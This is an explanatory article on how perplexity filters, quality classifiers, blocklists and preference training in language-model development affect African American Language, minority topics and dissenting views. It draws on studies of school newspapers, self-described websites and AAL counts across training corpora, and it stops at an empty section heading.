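# Do typicality-based quality signals suppress rare dialects, dissenting views and unusual truths?

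## How text and answers are scored for typicality

A large language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It learns these probabilities from an enormous collection of writing. Much of that writing comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has been growing since 2007. The archive holds adverts, menus, keyword lists and garbled pages alongside essays and recipes. Nobody can read billions of pages, so developers use automatic scores to choose which ones a model learns from. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes every such method as a function that gives each document a number and a rule that uses the number to keep, drop or repeat the document.

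Developers use scores again after this first round of learning, known as pretraining. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but has not yet been taught to act as an assistant. Much of that teaching is preference training, in which developers collect judgments about which of two answers is better, then train the model towards the kind of answer that people, or a model standing in for people, prefer.

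At both stages, many of the scores favour what is already common. The usual word for this quality is typicality, which means how closely a text resembles what is common according to a chosen model or reference collection. In most cases it is measured by the text's probability. Favouring typical text removes a lot of rubbish, but it may also remove a dialect that few web pages use, an opinion few people hold, or a correct answer few people would expect. Researchers have tested this much more thoroughly for dialect than for dissent or surprising truths.

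### Perplexity

The simplest typicality score is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model goes through the text from left to right, and at each position one notes the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, state the calculation in the form that filters use:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

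Here x is the text, n is the number of tokens, tᵢ is the token at position i, and p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model assigned to that token given the tokens before it. The sum is over all n tokens. *Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2020) writes the same quantity as the n-th root of the product of the inverse probabilities, which is easier to calculate by hand. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 10 means its uncertainty was, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

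If a model gives the four tokens of a sentence the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their inverses are 2, 4, 2 and 4. The product of the inverses is 64, and the sentence's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. A speaker of African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English used by many Black Americans, might say the same thing with a grammatical form that is rare in the model's training data, so that the two probabilities of 0.25 drop to 0.05. The inverses are then 2, 20, 2 and 20, their product is 1,600, and the perplexity is about 6.3. A filter that deletes text with a perplexity above 5 would keep the first sentence and delete the second, although they mean the same thing and each is correct in its own variety.

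The numbers in that example are invented, but the mechanism is general. The ranking depends on which model does the scoring, because perplexity measures how well a particular model predicts a text. A model trained mostly on AAL could rank the two sentences the other way round.

### Filters that measure typicality

Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, built the perplexity filter that several later datasets reuse. Their pipeline deletes duplicate paragraphs and sorts web pages by language. For each of 48 languages, it trains a 5-gram model on Wikipedia, an older kind of language model that needs little compute and predicts each token from the four before it. The pipeline then uses the model for each page's language to compute the perplexity of every paragraph, and divides the pages in that language into three bands of equal size. The "head" has the lowest perplexity and so reads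 most like Wikipedia, the "middle" comes next, and the "tail" has the highest. Wikipedia is the reference corpus, the collection that a filter treats as the example of good text.

Because the bands are equal, a third of the pages in every language fall in the tail, whatever the quality of the web in that language. Wenzek and colleagues set the thresholds separately for each language because perplexities were tightly clustered in some languages and widely spread in others. They attributed this difference more to the size of each Wikipedia than to the quality of the pages. The English model had about 45 times as much training text as the Gujarati one.

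They also chose not to delete the tail, because some of it might be useful for particular purposes. But *CCMatrix* (2019), a project that searches the web for sentences and their translations, ran the same pipeline and kept only documents with low perplexity. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the multilingual collection CC-100 as filtered in the same way. The bands are still in use. The developers of *Gaperon* (2025), a family of French and English models, kept French pages from the head if a second filter rated them high or medium, and from the middle only if it rated them high. They discarded the rest, including the whole tail.

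That second filter was a quality classifier, a kind of tool that has become more common than perplexity. Such a classifier is usually a small model trained to tell reference text from ordinary web text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers build and use one. They turn each document into a list of numbers that summarises its content and style, then fit a simple statistical model to separate equal numbers of documents from the reference set and the raw web. The model gives every web page a score between 0 and 1. Developers read this score as the chance that the page came from the reference set, and they keep the top-scoring fraction.

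It is tempting to read this score as closeness to the reference corpus, but Nait Saada and colleagues show that it is something slightly different. An ideal classifier gives a document x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / ( p_ref(x) + p_web(x) )

where p_ref(x) is how probable the document is in the reference set and p_web(x) is how probable it is on the raw web. Ranking pages by s is the same as ranking them by the ratio of the two. A page therefore does well by being likely in the reference set and unlikely on the ordinary web. Their experiments bear this out: with some reference sets, models trained on the most strictly selected pages predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered web. For a dialect it follows that rarity alone costs nothing. The form loses points when it is rarer in the reference set than on the web at large, which is what one would expect of a mainly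 spoken variety if the reference is an encyclopedia.

The two methods can disagree even when they share a reference. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) scored web pages on 50 topics with a perplexity filter and a classifier, both trained on Wikipedia. The two sets of topic scores had a rank correlation of only 0.382, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The two methods evidently measure different kinds of resemblance to Wikipedia, so a finding about one filter can't be assumed to hold for another without a test.

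The selection rule matters as much as the score. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced the model GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier with Wikipedia, books and pages linked from the forum site Reddit as the good examples. They kept a page whenever a random draw exceeded one minus its score, rather than applying a fixed cut-off, so that some unusual pages would get through. With the setting they chose, a page scoring 0.9 survives about 42% of the time, a page scoring 0.5 about 2.6% of the time, and a page scoring near zero about once in 500. Lucy and colleagues cite a test in which this filter preferred school newspapers from wealthier, urban areas. *The Pile* (2021), an open collection that copied this selection rule, reports that the share of web text kept ranged from 59% at the loosest setting to 6% at GPT-3's. It used a setting that kept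 24%.

The reference text doesn't have to be Wikipedia. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes DCLM-fastText, a widely used classifier that takes its good examples from a synthetic set of instructions and answers and from popular replies on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Text therefore counts as typical under this filter when it resembles a helpful explanation.

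A newer approach uses a large language model to grade pages instead of comparing them with a reference corpus. Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B grade 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, adding points as a page met more criteria. Grading every page this way would take too much computation, so they trained a small model to imitate the grades, ran it over their 15-trillion-token collection and kept pages with a grade of 3 or more. The resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu, reports that the filtering removed about 92% of the data. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applied the method to German pages and added grades for coherence and information value. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) used the original prompt for many languages,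 changing only the mention of the language.

This kind of grade is based on whether a page would suit a primary or grade school, not on how probable or common the page is. The prompt associates a low mark with a "disorganized manner and incoherent writing style". Typicality can still affect the grade, because school material mostly uses the standard variety of a language and because the grade depends on what the model treats as coherent writing. The size of this effect needs to be tested for each filter.

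### Filters that do not measure typicality

Pipelines also use rules that don't measure probability, and these can affect the same groups. The developers of C4, a widely used web collection, deleted every document containing any word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. They also dropped lines of fewer than three words and documents of fewer than five sentences. Penedo and colleagues, among other rules, remove documents in which at most 12% of lines end in punctuation, or in which at least two thirds of lines are shorter than 30 characters. One banned word is enough for the word list to exclude a page of predictable prose, while gibberish passes the length rules if its lines are long enough.

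Some developers prefer such rules. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens, cites earlier arguments against model-based quality filters and uses rules instead for its web text. Its developers were surprised that model-based filters seemed to pick up signals the rules had missed. So when a study reports that "filtering" removed a group's text, the first thing to check is which filter it used, because results from a word list are not evidence about typicality scoring.

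### Rewards for answers

Preference training scores a model's answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. Developers first fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers. They then have the fine-tuned model write two answers to each prompt and ask people which they prefer. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Finally, they adjust the fine-tuned model so that its answers score highly.

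The step from comparisons to numbers needs an assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from 1952 and is still the starting point in current work such as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026):

p(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / ( exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂)) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and r is the reward. If the rewards are equal, the rule predicts an even split. If one answer's reward is one point higher, the rule predicts that it wins about 73% of comparisons. Each answer has a single reward for all raters. If 73% of raters firmly favour one answer and 27% just as firmly favour the other, the fitted gap is the same as if every rater mildly preferred the first.

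Maximising the reward alone would push the assistant towards whatever answer the reward model scores highest, including odd answers on which the reward model is simply wrong. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant's probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the assistant where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, guarding against mode collapse, a large loss of variety in which a model gives a few answers again and again where many are valid. The best possible result of this trade-off has an exact form:

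π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β )

The left side, π*(y|x), is the probability that the fully trained assistant gives answer y to prompt x. On the right, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, which is normally the fine-tuned model rather than the raw base model. The reward is r(x,y), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the right side gives probabilities only after its values for all possible answers are scaled to add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues propose, skips the separate reward model and trains directly on the comparisons, but it has the same optimum.

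Suppose the starting model gives a common answer 70% of the time and a rarer, equally valid one 30%. If both get the same reward, these probabilities don't change. If the common answer gets one point more, the rare answer falls to about 14% at a β of 1, 5.5% at 0.5 and 0.002% at 0.1, even though the Bradley-Terry rule implies that more than a quarter of raters would choose it. This shift of probability towards answers that were already the most likely is called sharpening. If the rare answer gets the extra point instead, it rises from 30% to 76% at a β of 0.5.

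Typicality therefore always enters the formula through π_ref, since an answer the starting model rarely gives needs a large reward to become frequent. It may also enter through r, if raters like predictable wording for its own sake, but that is an empirical question. Training is often meant to move the model away from the frequencies in the data. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a good model should know about but not assert in half of its answers.

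### Removal, presence and behaviour

The claim that a score "suppresses" a group's language or views can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A filter can suppress a dialect most directly by removing a larger share of its documents. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined what was deleted by the word list used to filter C4, a collection of web text, using a statistical model trained on tweets to guess each document's dialect. The list removed 42% of the documents labelled African American English (also called African American Language, or AAL) and 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English.

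The word list's unequal removal rates explain little of the scarcity of African American English in C4. Documents labelled as African American English made up 0.07% of the data after filtering. Restoring the 42% of them that the list removed, along with everything it removed from other groups, would raise that share to only about 0.11%. Most of the scarcity came from what people publish on the web, what Common Crawl collects and C4's other filters. The dialect detector may also have contributed, since it learned from tweets and may miss the dialect in longer documents. Even a filter that removes documents from every group at the same rate can leave a group almost absent.

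Stricter selection can also change how the trained model behaves, which is what users encounter. Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on their full web collection predicted AAL tweets better than models trained on its educational subset. But predicting tweets is a different task from understanding a user or answering one well. The same distinctions apply to preference training, although it deletes no pages. A reward model may score the same content lower in one dialect, an assistant may give a view less often than people hold it, and a user may get worse help, but none of these guarantees the next.

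### Why rare text is hard to sort

Text can be atypical for many different reasons. A scanning error, a list of search keywords, a chemist's shorthand, a new finding and a sentence in AAL all contain tokens to which a model trained on Wikipedia assigns low probability. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens are on average, but not why, so a misspelt verb and a habitual *be* (the AAL form for something that happens regularly) can affect the score equally. Wenzek and colleagues found this mixture in the high-perplexity tail of their data, which contained keyword lists but also blog comments written the way people speak and specialist forums full of jargon.

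Loosening a filter brings back abusive text along with dialect text. In the comparison by Penedo and colleagues, the less filtered data improved predictions of AAL tweets, but also of text from 4chan and Gab, two sites known for abusive content. Developers who tighten the cut-off are usually trying to keep out abusive text, and they have a practical reason to use perplexity. Ankner et al. (2025), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, used a small model's perplexity scores to prune training data and raised a much larger model's average task performance by up to 2.04.

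The most predictable text was a poor choice for training when Marion and colleagues ranked web text by perplexity and trained separate models on the lowest, middle and highest parts of the ranking. The middle did best, and keeping only the middle half of the data beat using all of it by about 1%. However, they mainly measured how well the models predicted other pages from the same pre-cleaned crawl, so the result supports choosing moderately unusual text but does not show that text in a minority dialect would survive the filtering.

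## Quality filters tested on text with known authors

Web pages seldom carry reliable information about who wrote them, so a developer who filters billions of pages can't easily tell whose writing the filter has deleted. Two studies avoided this problem by scoring text from American school newspapers, which can be matched to census data by the school's address, and from websites whose owners describe themselves. The studies show a good deal about how filters treat writers from different places, classes and occupations, but much less about how they treat opinions, because neither study recorded what the writers thought.

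### School newspapers and the GPT-3 classifier

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, collected articles from high-school newspaper sites that shared a publishing template. After dropping schools with fewer than 100 articles and anything from outside 2010–2019, they had 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, with at least one school in every state. The sample leaves out schools with no website or a different template, so it is not random. It is useful because the genre changes little from school to school, with pupils writing for other pupils, mostly about school life, sport and the news.

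They then rebuilt the GPT-3 classifier from its published description, replacing the original collection of Reddit-linked pages with OpenWebText, an open imitation. The rebuilt classifier distinguished reference text from ordinary web pages with about 92% accuracy on text not used in training.

Pupils' articles scored lower than professional news, as expected from the reference corpus, but their scores varied widely. An interview in which a graduating pupil recalls a favourite class and recommends coffee scored 0.001, while a report on the American football player Colin Kaepernick's advertising campaign for Nike scored 0.99. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher, on a scale of 100, than those about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher. Scores rose by 9 points when an article's length doubled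 and were 5 points lower when it used "I", "we" or "you". Political argument therefore did not lower a text's score, but Gururangan and colleagues did not compare pieces for Trump with pieces against him.

They averaged the scores for each school and ran a regression to find out whose writing the classifier scored higher. A regression estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding the others constant. This one covered the 968 schools they could match to federal education data, excluding areas where the median home was worth $1 million or more. The table shows the change in a school's average score, in points out of 100, for the characteristics that mattered. The right-hand column comes from a second regression in the paper's appendix, which also includes the Republican share of the county's 2016 vote.

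| Characteristic | Main regression | With Republican vote share added |
|---|---|---|
| Rural share of the county's population, per 10 percentage points | −0.7 | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Adults with a university degree, per 10 percentage points | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Median home value, per doubling | +1.0 | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Number of pupils, per doubling | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Public rather than private school | +1.5 | +1.7 |
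| Republican vote share, per 10 percentage points | not included | −1.1 |
| Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. The main regression predicts a gap of about 9 points between two hypothetical schools. The higher-scoring school has 1,200 pupils and is in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $600,000. The other has 300 pupils and is in a half-rural county where the figures are 20% and $150,000. Under the random draw that GPT-3's developers used, an article scoring 0.39 has a 1.4% chance of being kept and one scoring 0.30 has a 0.8% chance, so the poorer school's article would be about 40% less likely to reach the training data. This calculation is only illustrative, because Gururangan and colleagues measured scores but did not run the draw, and its real effect would depend on how each school's articles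 spread around their average score.

An R² of 0.14 also leaves 86% of the variation between schools unexplained. Topic and length probably account for much of it, since they strongly affected the scores of the opinion pieces. The classifier does give higher scores to schools in wealthy, urban and educated areas, but a school's location predicts its score only weakly.

Another regression in the appendix added the racial make-up of each school. Home values were no longer significant, and the share of Asian pupils had a positive effect. The shares of Black and Hispanic pupils had no significant effect. However, pupils who speak African American Language at home may well write for the school paper in mainstream American English, so this result is weak evidence that the filter treats African American Language fairly.

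Schools in Democratic-leaning counties had higher average scores in the raw data, and the right-hand column shows that this pattern holds with the controls included. Rurality and home values are no longer significant once vote share is added. Gururangan and colleagues still preferred the regression without vote share, because Republican voting and rurality are so closely correlated that each can serve as a proxy for the other, and they thought wealth and geography were more likely to influence pupils' writing than parents' politics. That seems sensible, but their data can't settle which of these factors are causes.

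Politics could still affect the filter's scores through the reference corpus. Surveys cited in the paper found that 43% of Reddit's users in 2016 called themselves liberal and 19% conservative. The sites that appear most often in OpenWebText include the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. A classifier that treats these as examples of good text could come to favour their readers' vocabulary. We can't tell from the school data whether it does, because a county's vote reflects the politics of its adults rather than its student writers. A conservative column in a Boston school paper counts in the regression as text from a Democratic county.

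### Reliable news, graded essays and prize-winning books

A "quality" score should roughly agree with other standards of good writing. Gururangan and colleagues tested the classifier against three of them, starting with the factual reliability of news. Using a published list of outlets rated for accuracy, they scored 9,900 articles from reliable outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.085). With that many articles, a large difference would almost certainly have shown up. One article that scored 0.93 claimed that the German government was starving unvaccinated people, and another that scored 0.98 hinted that a global elite wanted to cull the population.

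These articles are the study's closest test of heterodox text, and the classifier rated them very highly. It evidently responds to the style of a news report, which a conspiracy site can imitate. A correct but unpopular claim written in the same style would presumably score well too. But the experiment compared outlets rather than claims, so it can't show whether an unusual claim scores slightly lower than a conventional one in otherwise identical prose.

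In a later experiment with a similar result, quality filters were more likely to keep harmful text than other text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, trained two GPT-3-style classifiers and ran them on web sentences that mention named people. The classifier trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences, but more than 90% of those that word lists or toxicity detectors had flagged as harmful. The one trained on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones.

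They mainly studied which people the deleted sentences mentioned, and these results were also unexpected. The OpenWebText classifier removed 45% of mentions of Western men and 33% of mentions of Western women, and the Wikipedia classifier also removed more mentions of men. The toxicity detectors and the more aggressive of two word lists mostly removed more mentions of women. But a sentence that mentions a woman may not have been written by one, so these results are evidence about who gets mentioned in the filtered text, not about whose writing the filters prefer.

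Gururangan and colleagues ran the classifier on 12,100 graded essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades. The essay question and the grade together explained 71% of the variation in scores, nearly all of it due to the question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, while essays on whether it is best to travel with a tour guide averaged 0.05. The travel question tends to prompt writing about personal experience, which fits the penalty for "I" and "you" in the school articles.

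Scores also varied widely among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. Non-fiction and novels did well, but poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction, even though some of the prize-winning books came from the same collection as the classifier's good examples. The classifier had learned from a reference corpus with far more long stretches of prose than verse or dialogue, and it gave poetry and plays low scores despite their literary merit.

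### Ten filters on ten million websites

School newspapers are a narrow genre, and the GPT-3 classifier is only one filter. Lucy and colleagues tested several filters on a much wider range of text. Their collection, *AboutMe*, contains 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their owner. From each of these pages they extracted the owner's main interest and, where possible, a country. For individuals they also extracted the roles people gave themselves, such as "teacher" or "mother". They then ran the filters on a different page, chosen at random from the same site, so the scores apply to a sample of what the person or organisation publishes and not to the self-description.

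Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters. Four were quality classifiers with different reference corpora, and one was the Wikipedia perplexity filter from *CCNet*. Another was a set of rules, written for the Gopher model, that removes pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. The other four were language detectors, which check whether a page is in English. For most of the filters that score pages, Lucy and colleagues simulated a strict developer who keeps only the top 10% of pages and a lenient one who removes only the bottom 10%. If a filter's scores were unrelated to group, the strict developer would keep about 10% of each group's pages and the lenient one would remove about 10%. Real filtering can be stricter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that 2.1% of the raw pool survives in DCLM-Baseline, a dataset built with the DCLM classifier, after duplicates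 and rule-breaking pages are also removed.

For each quality filter, the table shows the topic it kept most often under the strict setting and the topic it removed most often under the lenient one. It then shows the same for occupations and other roles.

| Filter | Topic kept most | Topic removed most | Role kept most | Role removed most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: Wikipedia, web links and books | News and media, 27% | Homes, 21% | Correspondent, 38% | Home inspector, 33% |
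| Classifier: pages linked from Reddit | News and media, 32% | Property sales, 20% | Game developer, 43% | Home inspector, 31% |
| Classifier: pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media, 28% | Personal blogs, 21% | Correspondent, 32% | Quilter, 25% |
| Classifier: Wikipedia | Universities and research, 26% | Cleaning and repairs, 22% | Laureate, 35% | Wedding planner, 21% |
| Perplexity: Wikipedia | Law, 24% | Fashion, 24% | Law clerk, 30% | Jewellery designer, 17% |

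Most of these preferences are easy to trace to the reference corpus. Wikipedia cites newspapers, Reddit users share links about games and software, and an encyclopedia covers composers far more than wedding planners. The filters' results also differ. Personal blogs are among the pages that the Reddit-based classifier keeps most often and also among those it removes most often, which suggests that blogs vary a great deal. The classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites removes blogs at twice the average rate.

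Using American survey ratings of occupational prestige, Lucy and colleagues found weak correlations, from 0.17 to 0.23, between an occupation's prestige and its average score from each of the five filters in the table. Salary was significantly related to scores only for the perplexity filter and the Gopher rules. Gaps between occupations were wider on pages that used a lot of the occupation's own vocabulary. Roles that a filter already favoured scored even higher on these pages, while the lowest-scoring roles scored no better or even worse.

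Topic affected scores more than geography did. In a regression on the Reddit-based classifier's scores, a news site scored 0.77 standard deviations above an otherwise similar site about art, whereas the largest gap between continents was about 0.11. All the characteristics together explained only 4% to 12% of the variation in the five quality filters' scores, so most of the variation was among pages within the same group, as with the school newspapers.

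Some developers now correct for topic by setting a separate quality threshold for each one. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), the pipeline behind Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, does this. It therefore compares a page about home repairs mainly with other pages about home repairs. This should weaken the preferences in the table, but it doesn't help groups whose pages score poorly within a topic.

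Quality filters do not always favour the powerful. They usually kept a larger share of individuals' pages than of organisations', although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editing. Under the strict setting, the classifier built on Wikipedia, web links and books kept 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organisations'. Individuals did better within most topics for nearly every filter. Organisations tend to publish shorter and more repetitive pages.

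Self-described atheists were unexpectedly among the least affected of the study's 780 roles under the Gopher rules, which removed pages from 16% of them, against 26% of individuals in general. Three other filters kept about 30% of atheists' pages under the strict setting. People who called themselves Christian or Catholic also did well, and one of the language detectors kept about 31% of their pages. Hypnotherapists did as well as atheists under the Gopher rules, although many doctors are suspicious of hypnotherapy.

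The figures for atheists are limited evidence, because they rest on roughly a thousand websites and nobody checked whether the scored pages had anything to do with religion. The most likely explanation is that people who say they are atheists on a personal site often write essays, and most of these filters give long, connected prose high scores. Still, the result counts against the idea that holding a minority belief is enough to get a person's writing removed.

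### English detection by region

Developers of English models usually run a language detector before any quality filter, and it makes more mistakes on pages from some regions than others. CLD2, one of four detectors that Lucy and colleagues tested, was 2.4 times more likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia than one from Northern Europe. The gap is partly due to subject matter, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were about industrial equipment, and lists of product specifications get low English scores wherever they come from. But Asian sites still had the lowest scores from all four detectors after controls for topic, page length and whether the site came from one of five core English-speaking countries.

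Lucy and colleagues read the paragraphs that the detectors had marked as not English. Some were in English but contained names of people, products and places that are rare in English-speaking countries. Others were in another language, because the page offered a translation or its author moved between languages. A detector that gives the whole page a single score can then discard the English text too. National wealth did not explain the pattern, since a weak relationship with gross domestic product disappeared when they excluded China, which has a large total output and is heavily filtered.

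The true losses are probably larger, because every site in the collection had already scored above 0.5 on the fastText detector, and the study omits English that scored lower. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that the Dolma 3 pipeline uses a threshold of 0.65 on a detector of the same type.

These errors matter for typicality because the perplexity filter scores text much as a language detector does. Across the 50 topics, its average scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with those of the language detector fastText, far higher than with those of the classifier trained on the same encyclopedia. Product lists probably explain much of this correlation. They contain few grammatical words such as "the" and "of", so a detector gives them low scores for English and a model trained on encyclopedia prose gives them high perplexity.

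The perplexity filter also resembled the language detectors in the regional results. With the controls in place, it scored Asian pages 0.17 standard deviations below European ones. Three of the four detectors showed gaps of 0.11 to 0.17, while the four quality classifiers showed gaps of only 0.02 to 0.09. A developer who uses both a language detector and a perplexity filter may therefore be making pages in unfamiliar kinds of English pass much the same test twice. Unlike the detectors and the perplexity filter, the Wikipedia classifier gave lower scores to sites from the core English-speaking countries than to sites from elsewhere, other things being equal.

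### Dissenting views

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of a pretraining quality filter on political, religious or heterodox opinion. Such a test would hold topic, length and style constant and vary only the author's position. The existing evidence comes from studies that measured related properties, such as a page's topic, the community it came from or the political balance of a finished dataset.

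Two current quality filters increase the share of text about politics and religion. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a cleaned web corpus into 24 topics and measured how each filter changed the mix. Politics rose from 7.9% of the corpus to 8.5% under the educational filter behind FineWeb-Edu and 12.4% under the DCLM classifier. Religion rose from 4.8% to 8.1% under the educational filter and 5.7% under DCLM. These filters therefore do not simply treat contentious subjects as low quality. The figures do not show whether the range of views widened or narrowed, since a corpus can gain many newspaper reports on an election while losing the pamphlets.

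The FineWeb results are weak evidence of narrowing. Penedo and colleagues found that the educational filter favoured a cluster of pages that they labelled "History, Culture, Politics", but the model trained on the filtered data was worse at predicting text from 4chan, Gab and the manosphere, a group of online communities hostile to feminism. These fringe political communities differ from a textbook in slang, tone and abuse as well as in opinion, so a filter that did not select for opinion at all could have produced the same change.

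Political balance has had a more careful study. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, took large random samples from several training datasets and had language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If quality filters removed right-leaning text, the more heavily filtered datasets should lean further left. They leaned less far:

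- The Pile and RefinedWeb, which Ceron and colleagues class as the least curated, had 2.55 and 2.27 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.
- Dolma 3 had 1.77.
- Dolmino 3, a smaller and more strictly filtered collection for a later stage of training, had 1.66.

All four datasets leaned the same way on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, though the strength of the lean varied on some issues. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation largely preserves a corpus's broad political orientation.

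That is reasonable evidence against a large partisan effect, but the datasets differ in their sources as well as their filters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one filter. The labelling also caught 75% of right-leaning news articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones, so the true lean may be stronger. Pages by pacifists, monarchists or critics of a scientific consensus may fit neither label, and a filter could remove all of them without changing the ratio of left to right.

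The classifier formula suggests that a filter of this type may penalise people who argue from experience, whichever side they take, and spare dissenters who write like reporters, because an encyclopedia contains much less first-person advocacy than the ordinary web. The low scores for personal essays and high scores for conspiracy sites are consistent with this, but it remains a conjecture. An easy first test would be to compare the scores of TOEFL essays that took opposite sides of the same question, since each question gave writers a claim to argue about. Gururangan and colleagues reported the scores only by question and grade.

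## Sixteen filters applied to African American Language

Dialect is easier to study than dissent because a program can look for it using the text alone. Researchers have studied African American Language (AAL) the most. The fullest study counted AAL documents in a dozen training corpora and scored a large sample with 16 filters. Most of the filters gave AAL lower scores, but the program used to identify AAL documents made so many mistakes that the size of the effect is hard to judge.

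### The C4 blocklist

The first large test examined the list of banned words used to filter C4, a list originally written to keep certain words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge and colleagues used a dialect detector trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and on US census data about race and ethnicity. The detector estimates the probability that a document's language is African American, Hispanic-aligned, White-aligned or "other", and the document gets the most probable label.

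The list removed 42% of the documents labelled African American and 32% of the Hispanic-aligned ones, but only 7.2% of those labelled "other". Much of the deleted text was harmless. In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, only 31% belonged to clusters that were mainly sexual, while other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics. The list was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation, including some about same-sex marriage. Dodge and colleagues advised developers not to use blocklists on web text at all. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) found that four pretraining filters and three filters for deployed models flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans too often, but it did not examine dialect.

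Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, found that the blocklist also changes the grammar of the AAL documents left in C4. They used a second program, which recognises 17 grammatical features of AAL, to compare these documents with and without the blocklist, and every feature was rarer with it. The zero copula, which leaves out "is" or "are" as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and much less common afterwards.

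A word list doesn't screen for grammar, so the banned words must occur more often in pages that use certain constructions. Deas and colleagues suggest that the list may therefore affect speakers differently depending on their region and class. Genre could also explain the change, because song lyrics contain more banned words than most writing and also differ in grammar.

### Counting AAL in twelve corpora

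Deas and colleagues used the same tweet-trained detector to search 12 mostly English corpora, and counted a document as AAL if AAL was the most likely of the four labels. They sampled 250 gigabytes from each of the four largest corpora and searched the others in full. The table lists C4 twice, with and without its blocklist. Olmo-mix and Dolmino-mix are collections used to train the OLMo 2 models.

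| Corpus | Share labelled AAL | Roughly one document in |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% | 560 |
| Dolma | 0.12% | 830 |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% | 830 |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% | 900 |
| The Pile | 0.08% | 1,250 |
| C4 | 0.07% | 1,400 |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% | 3,300 |
| Dolmino-mix | 0.03% | 3,300 |
| Olmo-mix (sample) | 0.02% | 5,000 |
| OpenWebText | 0.01% | 10,000 |
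| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| RedPajama | 0.007% | 14,000 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% | 110,000 |

RedPajama-v2, at the top, has had little filtering, while FineWeb-Edu, at the bottom, has had some of the strictest. The RedPajama-v2 figure is rough. Its margin of error is 0.09 points, and the published count of 684,099 labelled documents in a sample of 176 million gives a figure closer to 0.4%. The corpora also overlap, and 17% of all the AAL documents appear in more than one corpus.

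For comparison, Deas and colleagues note that about 80% of African Americans, or 10% of all Americans, speak AAL. We shouldn't expect the same share of web pages to be in AAL, because many of its speakers write in mainstream American English and companies publish a good part of the web. Comparing corpora with the same source is more informative. Developers made FineWeb-Edu by filtering FineWeb for educational value, and the AAL share fell by a factor of about 30, so a document labelled AAL was about one thirtieth as likely to survive as the average document. The contrast is much smaller in C4, where by these counts the blocklist removed 37% of the AAL documents, close to the earlier figure of 42%, and about 8% of the whole corpus.

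### The filter experiment

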